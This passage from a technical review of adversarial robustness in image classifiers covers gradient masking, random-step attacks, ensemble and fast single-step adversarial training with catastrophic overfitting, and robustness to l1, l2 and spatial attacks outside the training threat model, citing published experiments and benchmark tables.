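On the adversarially trained Inception v3, R+Step-LL caused more errors with one gradient step than the other attack did with two. If the two-gradient attack splits its budget evenly, both attacks first move every colour value by eight levels and then take a gradient step of eight levels. They differ only in the direction of the first move, so a random direction prepared the final step better than the direction of the network's own gradient. The experiment did not test random noise on its own, so it doesn't show that noise is more effective than a gradient step.

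The lead was 6.5 percentage points in top-1 error and 7.5 in top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the correct label is not among the network's top five predictions. With 10,000 images, random sampling shifts these error rates by about half a point, too little to explain the lead.

The distorted gradient near the image is a plausible explanation. A first step that follows it may end in a region where the next gradient is also of little use, as on the right-hand side of the one-coordinate example, whereas a random step has no such bias. Wiyatno and colleagues write in their review that random guesses should not give better directions than the actual gradient, so the result strengthens the suspicion of gradient masking.

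On the ordinary networks, the gradient at the image is a reasonable guide to which perturbations raise the loss, so an attack that uses half its budget on noise does 6 to 14 points worse than one that uses the whole budget on the gradient step.

The result on the adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 is harder to explain, because two gradient steps beat the random step there by about four points. By other measures, its gradients are masked just as badly as those of the adversarially trained Inception v3. Step-LL produces 8% of the loss that a strong multi-step attack produces on it, compared with 7% on Inception v3. Single-step examples from Inception v4 fool it 31.0% of the time and its own fool it 21.4% of the time, a gap of nearly ten points, the same as on Inception v3. Its gradient may still be useful as a first step, or a gradient step of eight levels may be enough to leave the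 distorted region. The published measurements are not enough to tell which.

The comparison is therefore a limited test for gradient masking. If a random first step works better than a gradient first step, the gradient at the image is probably misleading. But masking may still be present when the gradient step works better, as it did on Inception ResNet v2.

Results on MNIST digits show the same pattern, with exceptions. Adding the random step to FGSM (R+FGSM) raised the error of the adversarially trained design A from 2.2% to 14.8%, and raised the error of design B without input dropout from 4.3% to 40.6%. On design B with input dropout, where transferred examples had also done less damage than direct ones, the random step barely changed the error, which was 11.6% without it and 11.1% with it. The random step gave no consistent advantage on ordinary MNIST networks. One made slightly fewer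 errors under R+FGSM than under FGSM, and another made the same number under both.

### What the attack misses

The attack is still a weak approximation to the worst case. On the adversarially trained design C, R+FGSM caused errors on 17.1% of digits, while plain FGSM examples made on a different network caused errors on 29.3%. An evaluator who had run only R+FGSM would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least twelve points.

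Many-step attacks do much more damage. The iterative attack used twenty gradients, one for each one-level step, and raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error to 98.5%, compared with 64.8% for R+Step-LL. A network can even learn to withstand the two-step attack but not many-step ones. Tramèr and colleagues trained a digit classifier on R+FGSM examples, and it scored over 90% against R+FGSM but 18% against twenty-step PGD.

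R+Step-LL examples also transfer badly. The adversarially trained Inception v3 misclassified 36.3% of plain Step-LL examples made on Inception v4, and adding the random step reduced this to 31.4%. The drop was larger for examples made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 and tested on the ordinary one. There the random step reduced the error rate from 36.4% to 26.7%, not far above the ordinary network's 22.0% on clean images. A likely reason is that about half of the colour values return to their original settings, which leaves less of the pattern that different networks share. The gradient at the shifted image may also be more specific to one network. Kurakin and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the poor transfer of iterative attacks, which is that they overfit to the source network's parameters.

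The random step restores the expected order, in which white-box attacks are stronger than black-box attacks. For every network in the ImageNet test, R+Step-LL caused more errors when the attacker computed it on the target network than when they transferred it from another.

An attacker without the network's parameters can also use the method if the target returns confidence scores. The attacker shifts the image at random, nudges each colour value slightly up and down, and estimates the gradient from the changes in the scores. Doing this one value at a time takes 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image. If the target returns only a label, tiny nudges usually leave the label unchanged, so the method fails.

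### The objection that it is only one step of PGD

R+FGSM is nearly the same as PGD stopped after one step, because PGD also starts from a random point. Tramèr and colleagues call their attack a single-step variant of PGD.

R+FGSM and one-step PGD use the perturbation budget differently. Wang and Zhang, who use one-step PGD in training, draw the starting point uniformly from the whole region the budget allows, take a gradient step of the full $\varepsilon$ and project the result back into the region. On a linear loss, an input value whose random start increases the loss ends at the edge of the budget, and one whose start decreases the loss ends, on average, halfway between its original value and that edge. The attack therefore gets three quarters of FGSM's expected increase in loss, whereas R+FGSM with $\alpha = \varepsilon/2$ gets half. Both attacks compute a single gradient, so one-step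 PGD may well be the better one.

The objection is weaker against the experiment. A full PGD attack differs from FGSM in its random start, its shorter steps and its repeated gradient computations, and if it succeeds where FGSM fails, any of these might be the reason. Kurakin and colleagues had already broken the adversarially trained Inception v3 with twenty gradient steps. Their result was compatible with a network that truly resisted attacks that need little computation and failed only under a more thorough search.

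R+Step-LL more than doubled the error rate, even though it still computed only one gradient and used less of the budget for the gradient step. The smaller gradient step should have weakened the attack if the network's gradients were informative. The network had become robust only to single-step attacks that computed their gradient at the original image, although its scores had suggested robustness to single-step attacks in general.

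## Training methods meant to resist the two-step attack

An obvious defense against the two-step attack is to train on it. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST, the network learned to resist R+FGSM but was only 18% accurate against twenty-step PGD. The random step changes where the attack computes its gradient, but the network's parameters still determine that gradient. Training can therefore still reach a degenerate minimum by making the gradients misleading at the shifted points too.

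### Examples from networks that do not change

Tramèr and colleagues proposed a different repair, ensemble adversarial training, which generates some of the adversarial training examples on other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. These perturbations do not depend on $\theta$, the parameters being trained, so no update to $\theta$ can weaken them. The network being trained can lower its loss on such an image only by classifying it better. Since adversarial examples often transfer between networks, the researchers expected these perturbations to approximate the inner maximum reasonably well.

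Step-LL examples, made either on the network in training or on one of the fixed networks, replaced half of the images in each batch. Developers can compute the fixed networks' gradients once, in advance, so a batch takes less computation on average than in ordinary adversarial training. However, Inception v3 needed about 280 epochs, or passes through the training data, instead of 187, because the images were harder and the batches were smaller.

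The table gives top-1 error rates at a budget of 16/256. The last column shows the highest error across twenty attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

| Network and training | Clean | Own Step-LL | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
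| Inception v3, ensemble with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding a third fixed network hardly helped against transferred attacks, and it made Inception v3 much weaker against its own Step-LL examples. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the network being trained, and little from the variety of the examples.

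The method also reduced gradient masking. On Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL produced 14% of the loss of a strong multi-step attack, up from 8% after ordinary adversarial training. Two gradient steps were again a stronger attack than a random step followed by one gradient step, as on undefended networks. But white-box R+Step-LL and multi-step attacks caused about as many errors as before, so the network was still not robust to attackers who used its gradients, even though the gradients had become more informative.

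Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error from future black-box attacks, which holds only if those attacks are not "much stronger" on average than the ones used in training. The NIPS 2017 competition on adversarial examples seemed to support the method. Entrants attacked the defences without access to their internals, and each defence was scored by its average accuracy over all the submitted attacks. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first development round, scoring 95.3%, while the runner-up scored 89.9%. The organisers had chosen easy images, and the network labelled 97.9% of them correctly without any attack.

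A defense's accuracy could vary widely between attacks even when its average was high. The winner of the final round averaged 95.3%, but some attacks cut its accuracy to 11.8%. Another entry kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack. It randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network that Tramèr and colleagues had released.

In a preface added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concede that newer transfer attacks reduce their most robust network's accuracy to 22%, compared with 73% in their own tests, with nearly the same perturbation budget. These attacks transfer better because they use techniques such as momentum, altered copies of the image, and gradients taken through a network's shortcut connections. Ensemble training still helps somewhat against them, but the researchers say that multi-step adversarial training, which others had since made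 work on ImageNet, supersedes it.

### Random starts and catastrophic overfitting

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) made single-step training work with a random start and a suitable step size, a result the same preface calls surprising. The method, usually called FGSM-RS, is the one-step form of PGD described earlier. It starts at a random point within the budget, takes a gradient step of size $\alpha$, which can equal or exceed the budget, and projects the result back into the budget. According to the preface, networks trained this way are nearly as robust to white-box attacks as those trained with multi-step methods, provided that developers tune the step sizes and stop training early enough.

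Early stopping matters because of a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. At some point in training, accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to 0%, even on the training images, while the network still resists the single-step attack. Starting the attack from the unperturbed image or using too large a step makes this more likely, and some learning-rate schedules and training lengths can also trigger it.

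A collapse in robustness does not show up in the training loss, so Wong and colleagues periodically run PGD on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy on that batch collapses. The check adds little computation because the batch is small, and the developer keeps a network from before the collapse.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) records such a collapse on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. In one epoch of plain FGSM training, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%. Pan measured accuracy every 25 batches, and the steep part of the fall lasted about 75 batches. Accuracy on clean images rose during the collapse, so a developer who monitored only clean and FGSM accuracy would have thought training was going well.

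A PGD check with too few steps can mislead in the same way. During the collapse, robust accuracy measured with three PGD steps of two levels each rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD broke the network. Even a long PGD attack can overstate the remaining robustness. In two collapsed networks trained with a different method, Pan measured accuracies of 25.6% and 24.6% against fifty-step PGD, but only 7.6% and 7.5% against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

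### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by making the training perturbations more diverse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this with a modified form of ten-step PGD training, which reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for the standard form. Plain FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00%. They concluded that diversity is not crucial.

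Their own explanation is that the random start makes the perturbation shorter. FGSM moves every one of the $d$ colour values by $\varepsilon$, so its perturbation has length $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$. With a random start and $\alpha = \varepsilon$, half of the values reach the edge of the budget and the rest end anywhere between zero and $\varepsilon$, provided that the gradient's signs are unrelated to the start. The mean squared change is then

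$$\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13\,\varepsilon^2 = \tfrac23\,\varepsilon^2,$$

and the typical length is about 18% shorter than FGSM's. A linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance, so the single step is more likely to find a damaging change. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found that the random start stops working at larger budgets, where even the shortened step is long.

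Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, propose instead that the random start helps a network recover after it begins to overfit. They removed the random start from FGSM training and ran PGD training for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. It collapsed several times but recovered each time and ended up robust. FGSM training with a random start overfitted after about 15,000 batches and did not recover. The experiment shows that a random start isn't necessary if something else makes the network recover, but it doesn't rule out that shorter perturbations delay the collapse.

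A random start may mostly delay the collapse rather than prevent it. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, found that it moved the collapse on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore proposed to train against the misleading gradients directly. Their method, GradAlign, adds a multiple of the following penalty to the training loss:

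$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\eta}\Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is zero if the gradients at the original and shifted images point the same way, and one if they are at right angles. A low penalty makes it harder for local distortions in the loss around the image to obscure the direction in which the loss rises. But the penalty requires extra gradient computations at every training step, which offsets some of the computation saved by using a single-step attack.

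Noise-augmented FGSM, or N-FGSM, costs no more than FGSM-RS. Pau de Jorge and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It uses stronger noise and, as *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) describes, omits the projection back into the budget:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\eta, y)\big),$$

with every value of $\eta$ drawn uniformly from $-k\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$. For example, with a budget of eight levels, $k = 2$ and $\alpha = \varepsilon$, a colour value can change by up to 24 levels during training. Evaluators still hold the attacker to eight.

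N-FGSM counts against the explanation based on shorter perturbations. With $\alpha = \varepsilon$, its mean squared change is $(1 + k^2/3)\,\varepsilon^2$ if noise and gradient signs are unrelated, always more than FGSM's $\varepsilon^2$. With $k = 2$, the typical perturbation is about 53% longer than FGSM's, yet N-FGSM training is less prone to collapse, so length alone cannot determine whether a network overfits.

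### Steps that overshoot

Some newer explanations begin with adversarial examples that fail to mislead the network. Runqi Lin calls these examples abnormal in the doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. They have a lower loss than the clean image. The rippled one-dimensional loss described earlier produces one, because the single step reduces the loss from 1.2 to 0.05.

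Lin argues that a slight distortion of the decision boundary produces a few abnormal examples, and that training on these increases the distortion, which produces more of them. In training at 16/255, the collapse came at the ninth epoch and coincided with a surge in abnormal examples. Adding a penalty that suppressed these examples prevented the collapse.

Results for this remedy under AutoAttack vary widely. In Pan's comparison at 8/255, a version with added noise reached 47.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so at least one run must have failed badly.

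Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (*SORA*, 2026) attribute both the abnormal examples and the collapse to the fixed step size. They measured the accuracy of a collapsed network, trained at eight levels, against FGSM steps of different lengths. It did well against a six-level step but badly against a two-level step, although a smaller step should be easier to resist. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has learned to do well at particular distances from the image.

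PertAlign, a warning signal, is the cosine similarity between the gradient the attack uses and the gradient at the resulting adversarial example. The second gradient takes little extra computation because the weight update already does most of it. In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The share of abnormal examples changed later, which suggests that these examples may be an early consequence of the distortion rather than its origin, though they could still make it worse.

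SORA uses the same two gradients to choose the step size. It is a second-order method because the change between them reveals the curvature of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient before the step and $g'$ the gradient after it. The method calculates

$$v = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)^{\top} g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \min\left(2\varepsilon,\; \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right),$$

and uses the maximum, $2\varepsilon$, if $v$ is 1 or more. On a linear loss $g'$ equals $g$, so $v$ is 1 and the step is as long as possible. With a budget of eight levels, the maximum is sixteen. If curvature lowers $v$ to 0.5, the step shrinks to about ten levels, and at $v = 0$ to about five. SORA smooths $v$ over recent batches, applies the result to the next batch, and draws a separate step for each colour value between zero and $\alpha^*$.

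On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, SORA had 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and the penalty on abnormal examples both had 1.9%. The differences were much smaller on a 100-class version of ImageNet, with 18.6% for SORA, 17.2% for the penalty and 15.5% for N-FGSM.

On PathMNIST, adapting the step size to the curvature of the loss mattered far more than random variation between colour values. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2% without the adaptation, and to 45.4% without the variation. Teymourian and colleagues present variation as important for avoiding the collapse, but this result agrees better with Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who found that diversity was not crucial.

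### Hidden triggers and drifting weights

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data that the network learns to respond to. They propose that FGSM perturbations contain faint patterns specific to each class and that the network develops a separate pathway to recognise them. This resembles label leaking, where the perturbation reveals the correct label.

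To test the idea that regular patterns in the perturbations matter, Zhao and colleagues kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and penalised new perturbations that resembled it. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the penalty raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of FGSM training with a random start from 0.0% to 14.8%. This supports the idea, but after a collapse the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely. Zhao and colleagues also concede that, for one of the two training methods they examined, class patterns make up only a marginal part of the perturbations.

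Backdoor defences gave mixed results. One epoch of training on clean images could restore a collapsed network, but the collapse tended to return when adversarial training resumed. Collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights, and penalising these weights was a more lasting remedy. Zhao and colleagues multiply each weight's distance from its layer's average size by $e^{r-10}$, where $r$ is that distance divided by the average, and add the total to the loss. The multiplier is about 0.007 for $r = 5$ and 7.4 for $r = 12$, so the penalty falls almost entirely on extreme weights.

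All three runs with this penalty stayed stable and ended at 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255. A second training method, which reuses perturbations from earlier epochs as starting points, collapsed in all three runs without the penalty and ended at 0.0%, but reached 22.2% with it. GradAlign collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs.

Pan's experiments contradict the idea that a small part of the network is responsible. Pan took a collapsed network and reset the blocks of weights that had changed most, enough to cover the top 20% of the change, to their earlier values. Accuracy against ten-step PGD rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage was widespread. Both findings might hold, because Pan restored whole blocks at a smaller budget, while Zhao and colleagues looked for individual outlying weights. But if outlying weights alone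 had formed the harmful pathway, restoring the most changed blocks should probably have recovered more accuracy.

Pan explains the collapse as a drift of the weights that the training objective does little to correct. During training, Pan saved both the current weights $w$ and their running average $\bar{w}$, which changes more slowly:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w.$$

The averaged network kept 44% to 46% accuracy against ten-step PGD while the current weights lost their robustness. Pan then moved step by step from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training objective stayed within 7.5% of its starting level and was no better at the end, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared. On this evidence, training had not found a better solution by its own objective, whereas in Tramèr and colleagues' account, training reaches a degenerate minimum because the loss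 there is low.

Another of Pan's conclusions weakens the case for random drift. Pan took these measurements on plain FGSM training, but concludes elsewhere in the paper that the drift in such networks has a persistent direction and eventually moves the average too. Random noise would not produce a persistent direction, so something in plain FGSM training seems to push the weights towards the collapse, as the older explanation predicts, even if the loss changes little on the way.

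Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best value. The resets did not fix plain FGSM training, so Pan combined them with a loss that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The combination stayed robust in all four CIFAR-10 runs, averaging 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas training with the same loss but no resets collapsed in two of four.

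Pan points out that four successes are still compatible with a failure rate as high as 53%. The results can also be sensitive to the trigger's threshold. In one run, a threshold of eight points led to a final accuracy of 50.6%, while a threshold of ten reset the weights one epoch later and led to only 7.9%. One collapsed network kept a high PGD accuracy on the held-out images while failing on the test set, so this check would have missed the collapse.

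### Cost against multi-step training

The most consistent comparison uses results from Pan and Yao's *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which tests more than twenty methods with the same network designs and training settings, without extra data. Pan measured the reset method under the same protocol. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs where it exceeds two points.

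| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% ± 3.8 |
| FGSM with random start | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 21.4% ± 2.2 | 16.3% |
| Penalty on abnormal examples, with noise | 47.4% | 22.7% | 8.7% ± 11.7 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
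| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

The second PGD row is the fairer comparison for the single-step methods because it uses weight averaging, which they also benefit from. Averaging adds about six points to PGD on CIFAR-10, and several single-step methods seem to beat multi-step PGD when compared with the row that lacks it. Averaging is also one reason plain FGSM scores 37% here instead of close to zero. The other reason is that the benchmark selects the best epoch by PGD accuracy on held-out images, which excludes most of the damage from a collapse late in training.

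On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and GradAlign are two to three points behind PGD with averaging, while Pan's method is level with it. On the other two datasets, Pan's method is slightly ahead of PGD with averaging. The resets never occurred on those two datasets, so the gains came from the modified loss and do not support the drift explanation.

A run of Pan's method takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the fastest of the strong single-step methods and about two hours for multi-step PGD. Without resets, however, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, so a developer would need two attempts on average to get one robust network. Two attempts take 2.1 hours, about as long as a single PGD run.

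Such timings also leave out the time spent on tuning. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older single-step methods on PathMNIST. They found no working settings for some methods, and for others the settings that worked on PathMNIST performed much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10. Single-step training can now match multi-step training on familiar benchmarks with about half the computation, but on a new dataset a developer still needs a strong multi-step attack to check whether it worked.

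## Attacks outside the perturbations used in training

Even a strong multi-step attack tests a network only against the changes its threat model allows. The two-step attack, like any attack inside the threat model, stays within the budget used in training. Attacks outside the threat model make changes that the defender never claimed the network could resist, such as turning a few black pixels white or rotating the picture. Good PGD training protects a network against many attacks within the training budget but may do nothing against these other changes.

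*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines a threat model as assigning to each image $x$ a set $N(x)$ of images that the attacker may submit instead. It calls an attacker unforeseen if the attacker can use a strictly larger threat model than the one the defender trained for. The worst loss over a larger set is never lower, so robust accuracy can only stay the same or fall. An attack within the defender's threat model tightens the upper bound on the robust accuracy that the defender claimed, while an attack outside it measures robust accuracy under a different threat model.

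### What an ℓ∞ budget leaves out

The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line length. ℓ0 denotes the number of pixels changed.

An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels with values from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.3, the largest change inside the ℓ∞ budget moves every pixel by 0.3, and its ℓ2 length is

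$$\sqrt{784 \times 0.3^2} = 0.3 \times 28 = 8.4 .$$

The budget allows each of the 784 pixels to change by up to 0.3. Changing every pixel by 0.3 stays within the budget and has an ℓ2 length of 8.4. Turning a single black pixel white has a length of only 1, but it falls outside the budget because that pixel changes by more than 0.3. A guarantee for the whole budget therefore covers every ℓ2 change only up to a length of 0.3, and the same holds for ℓ1.

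Tests with random changes seldom reveal this gap. A random change of ℓ2 length 2 spreads over all the pixels and typically moves the most affected one by about 0.24, so about 98% of such changes stay inside the box. An attacker can leave the box with a change of the same length by turning four pixels from black to white.

### The MNIST network under other norms

Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to attack their PGD-trained MNIST network, which had kept 89% accuracy in their own tests, within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the ℓ∞ limit. They made adversarial examples on three ordinary networks of the same design and tested on 1,000 digits whether these also fooled the PGD-trained network. Their elastic-net attack searches for an image $x'$ that minimises

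$$c \cdot f(x') + \beta \|x' - x\|_1 + \|x' - x\|_2^2 ,$$

where $f$ is small when the ordinary networks favour a wrong label by a chosen margin. The ℓ1 term, weighted by $\beta$, favours changes to few pixels.

With a moderate margin, 94.5% of the elastic-net examples fooled the PGD-trained network. Their perturbations had an average ℓ1 size of 34, equivalent to turning 34 of the 784 pixels from black to white. Transferred PGD examples fooled the network 99.9% of the time, but only with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.8 and an average ℓ1 size of 270. This comparison favors the elastic-net attack, because a budget above 0.5 lets PGD erase the digit. Sharma and Chen also judged from sample pictures that their changes were less visible, but did not test this on other people.

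Retraining the network with a larger per-pixel budget of 0.4 did not help. Its accuracy fell to 11.35% even on clean digits, which is what it would score by answering "1" every time.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, attacked the PGD-trained network directly in three norms and kept the most successful attack for each image. They compared it with an ordinary network, with a network that first rounds every pixel to black or white, and with their own "analysis by synthesis" design, which learns a generative model of each digit and chooses the digit whose model best explains the image.

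| Network | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ2 budget 1.5 | 12 pixels (ℓ0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| PGD-trained in ℓ∞ | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| Rounded pixels | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The PGD-trained network kept nearly all of its ℓ∞ score. Under ℓ2 attacks it did better than the ordinary network but lost most of its accuracy, and when the attacker could change a few pixels freely, it did worse than the ordinary network. Changing at most four pixels was enough to make it misclassify half of the digits, compared with nine pixels for the ordinary network. No design did best in every column, and the ranking depends partly on the budgets. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35 instead of 0.3, the rounded version of analysis by synthesis would have clearly beaten the PGD-trained network.

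Gradient-based attacks would have missed most of the PGD-trained network's weakness to ℓ2 perturbations. A multi-step ℓ2 attack left its accuracy at 88%, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, reduced it to 37%. Mądry and colleagues had reported a median ℓ2 distance of more than 5 to the nearest adversarial example, but the Boundary Attack found a median of 1.4.

### Thresholds and rounded pixels

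*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) traced the misleading ℓ2 result to the network's first layer. Some filters learned in training output zero until a pixel exceeds about 0.3 and then respond strongly, while others activate at about 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are black or white, so an ℓ∞ attack limited to 0.3 rarely pushes a pixel across either threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can push a few black pixels past 0.3, but these filters have zero gradient below the threshold, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to change. Although the network's gradients are informative within its training budget, they are misleading outside it, so evaluations there also need attacks that don't use gradients.

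Tramèr and colleagues had already put a step that rounds each pixel to black or white in front of an ordinary network, without any adversarial training. In an average MNIST image, only 6% of the pixels have values between 0.2 and 0.8, so changing each pixel by at most 0.3 can alter no more than about 6% of the rounded pixels. Under a multi-step white-box attack, the network's error rate was at most 11.4%, about the same as the PGD-trained network's.

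Schott and colleagues measured 64% for their rounded network, so this equivalence is less exact. Their figure may be lower because they used several attacks, including one with a substitute gradient that ignores the rounding step, since rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. The median ℓ∞ distance to an adversarial example was still 0.34 for both their rounded network and the PGD-trained one. Rounding accounts for much of the ℓ∞ robustness on MNIST, but it does not carry over to photographs because they have many intermediate values.

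Both approaches failed under a slightly wider threat model. When Tramèr and colleagues rotated each digit by 20° and then ran a multi-step ℓ∞ attack, the rounded and PGD-trained networks both fell to 65% accuracy. Rotation alone caused an error rate below 5%. When they also flipped five random pixels, both networks' accuracy fell below 50%.

### Rotations and translations

Rotation moves the edges of a digit, so many pixels change between black and white, and the rotated image can be far from the original in every norm discussed so far. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size in each direction. These attacks have only three parameters, so they could try every combination of 31 angles and 25 shifts, or 775 versions of each image.

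| Dataset and training | No attack | One random transformation | Gradient attack | All 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 81.2% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 33.2% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, ℓ∞ training made the network more vulnerable, mainly to shifts. The most damaging shift alone reduced accuracy to 34% for the ℓ∞-trained network and 90% for the ordinary one, while the most damaging rotation alone left both at about 71%. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy under attack by only three points and lowered clean accuracy by twelve.

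The gradient attack took 200 steps but missed most failures. The loss has many low peaks and flat regions as the angle and shift vary, so gradient steps get stuck. Even picking the worst of ten random transformations caused more errors in all four cases. Evaluators can search nearly all of this small threat model with a grid, which is impossible for an ℓ∞ box, although a finer grid might find more errors.

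Developers can also train against these transformations. Training with random rotations and shifts raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the full search to 58.9%, and training on the worst of ten random transformations raised it to 69.2%. The obvious next step is to combine such training with PGD.

### Training on several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some tasks, no network can resist two kinds of perturbation at once. In their example, the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with a fixed probability, say 95%, and otherwise equals $-y$. Each of $d$ weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.02, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the sign of the sum of all the weak features gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

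An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of $2\eta$, here 0.04, can shift every weak feature so that together they point to the wrong label, but can hardly touch $x_0$. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 2 can reverse $x_0$ but can hardly affect the sum of the weak features. A classifier can rely on whichever features a known attacker cannot reach. To see why it cannot resist both attackers, compare two inputs:

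- The ℓ∞ attacker takes an input with label +1 and reverses the weak features. The strong feature still points to +1, and the weak ones now point to −1.
- The ℓ1 attacker takes an input with label −1 and reverses the strong feature. The strong feature now points to +1, and the weak ones still point to −1.

The two inputs have the same distribution but opposite labels, so any prediction that is correct under one attack is wrong under the other. The two accuracies therefore add up to 100% and average 50%, the same as guessing. Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. They caution that these distributions are much simpler than real data, so the results may not mean that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

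To measure the trade-off on real images, they trained networks on several attacks. Their "max" method runs every attack on each training image and trains on the result with the highest loss, while the "avg" method trains on all the results. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for the max method on 1,000 test images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ1 budget of 2000/255. The ℓ1 budget is enough to move about eight colour values through their whole range.

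| Training | ℓ∞ attacks | ℓ1 attacks | Worse of the two per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| ℓ1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, max method | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Without a trade-off, one network could have reached 66.2% in the last column, so resisting both attacks lowered the result by about five points. This loss is moderate compared with the large gain over ℓ∞ training alone.

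Results on MNIST were worse. Networks trained separately on each attack type reached accuracies of 91.1% against ℓ∞ attacks, 78.5% against ℓ1 and 71.8% against ℓ2, but one network trained on all three scored only 52.4% against the worst attack for each image. It had learned the same thresholds as the ℓ∞-trained network and masked its gradients against ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. Its accuracy against ℓ2 changes was 75.7% under PGD but 59.7% under the Boundary Attack.

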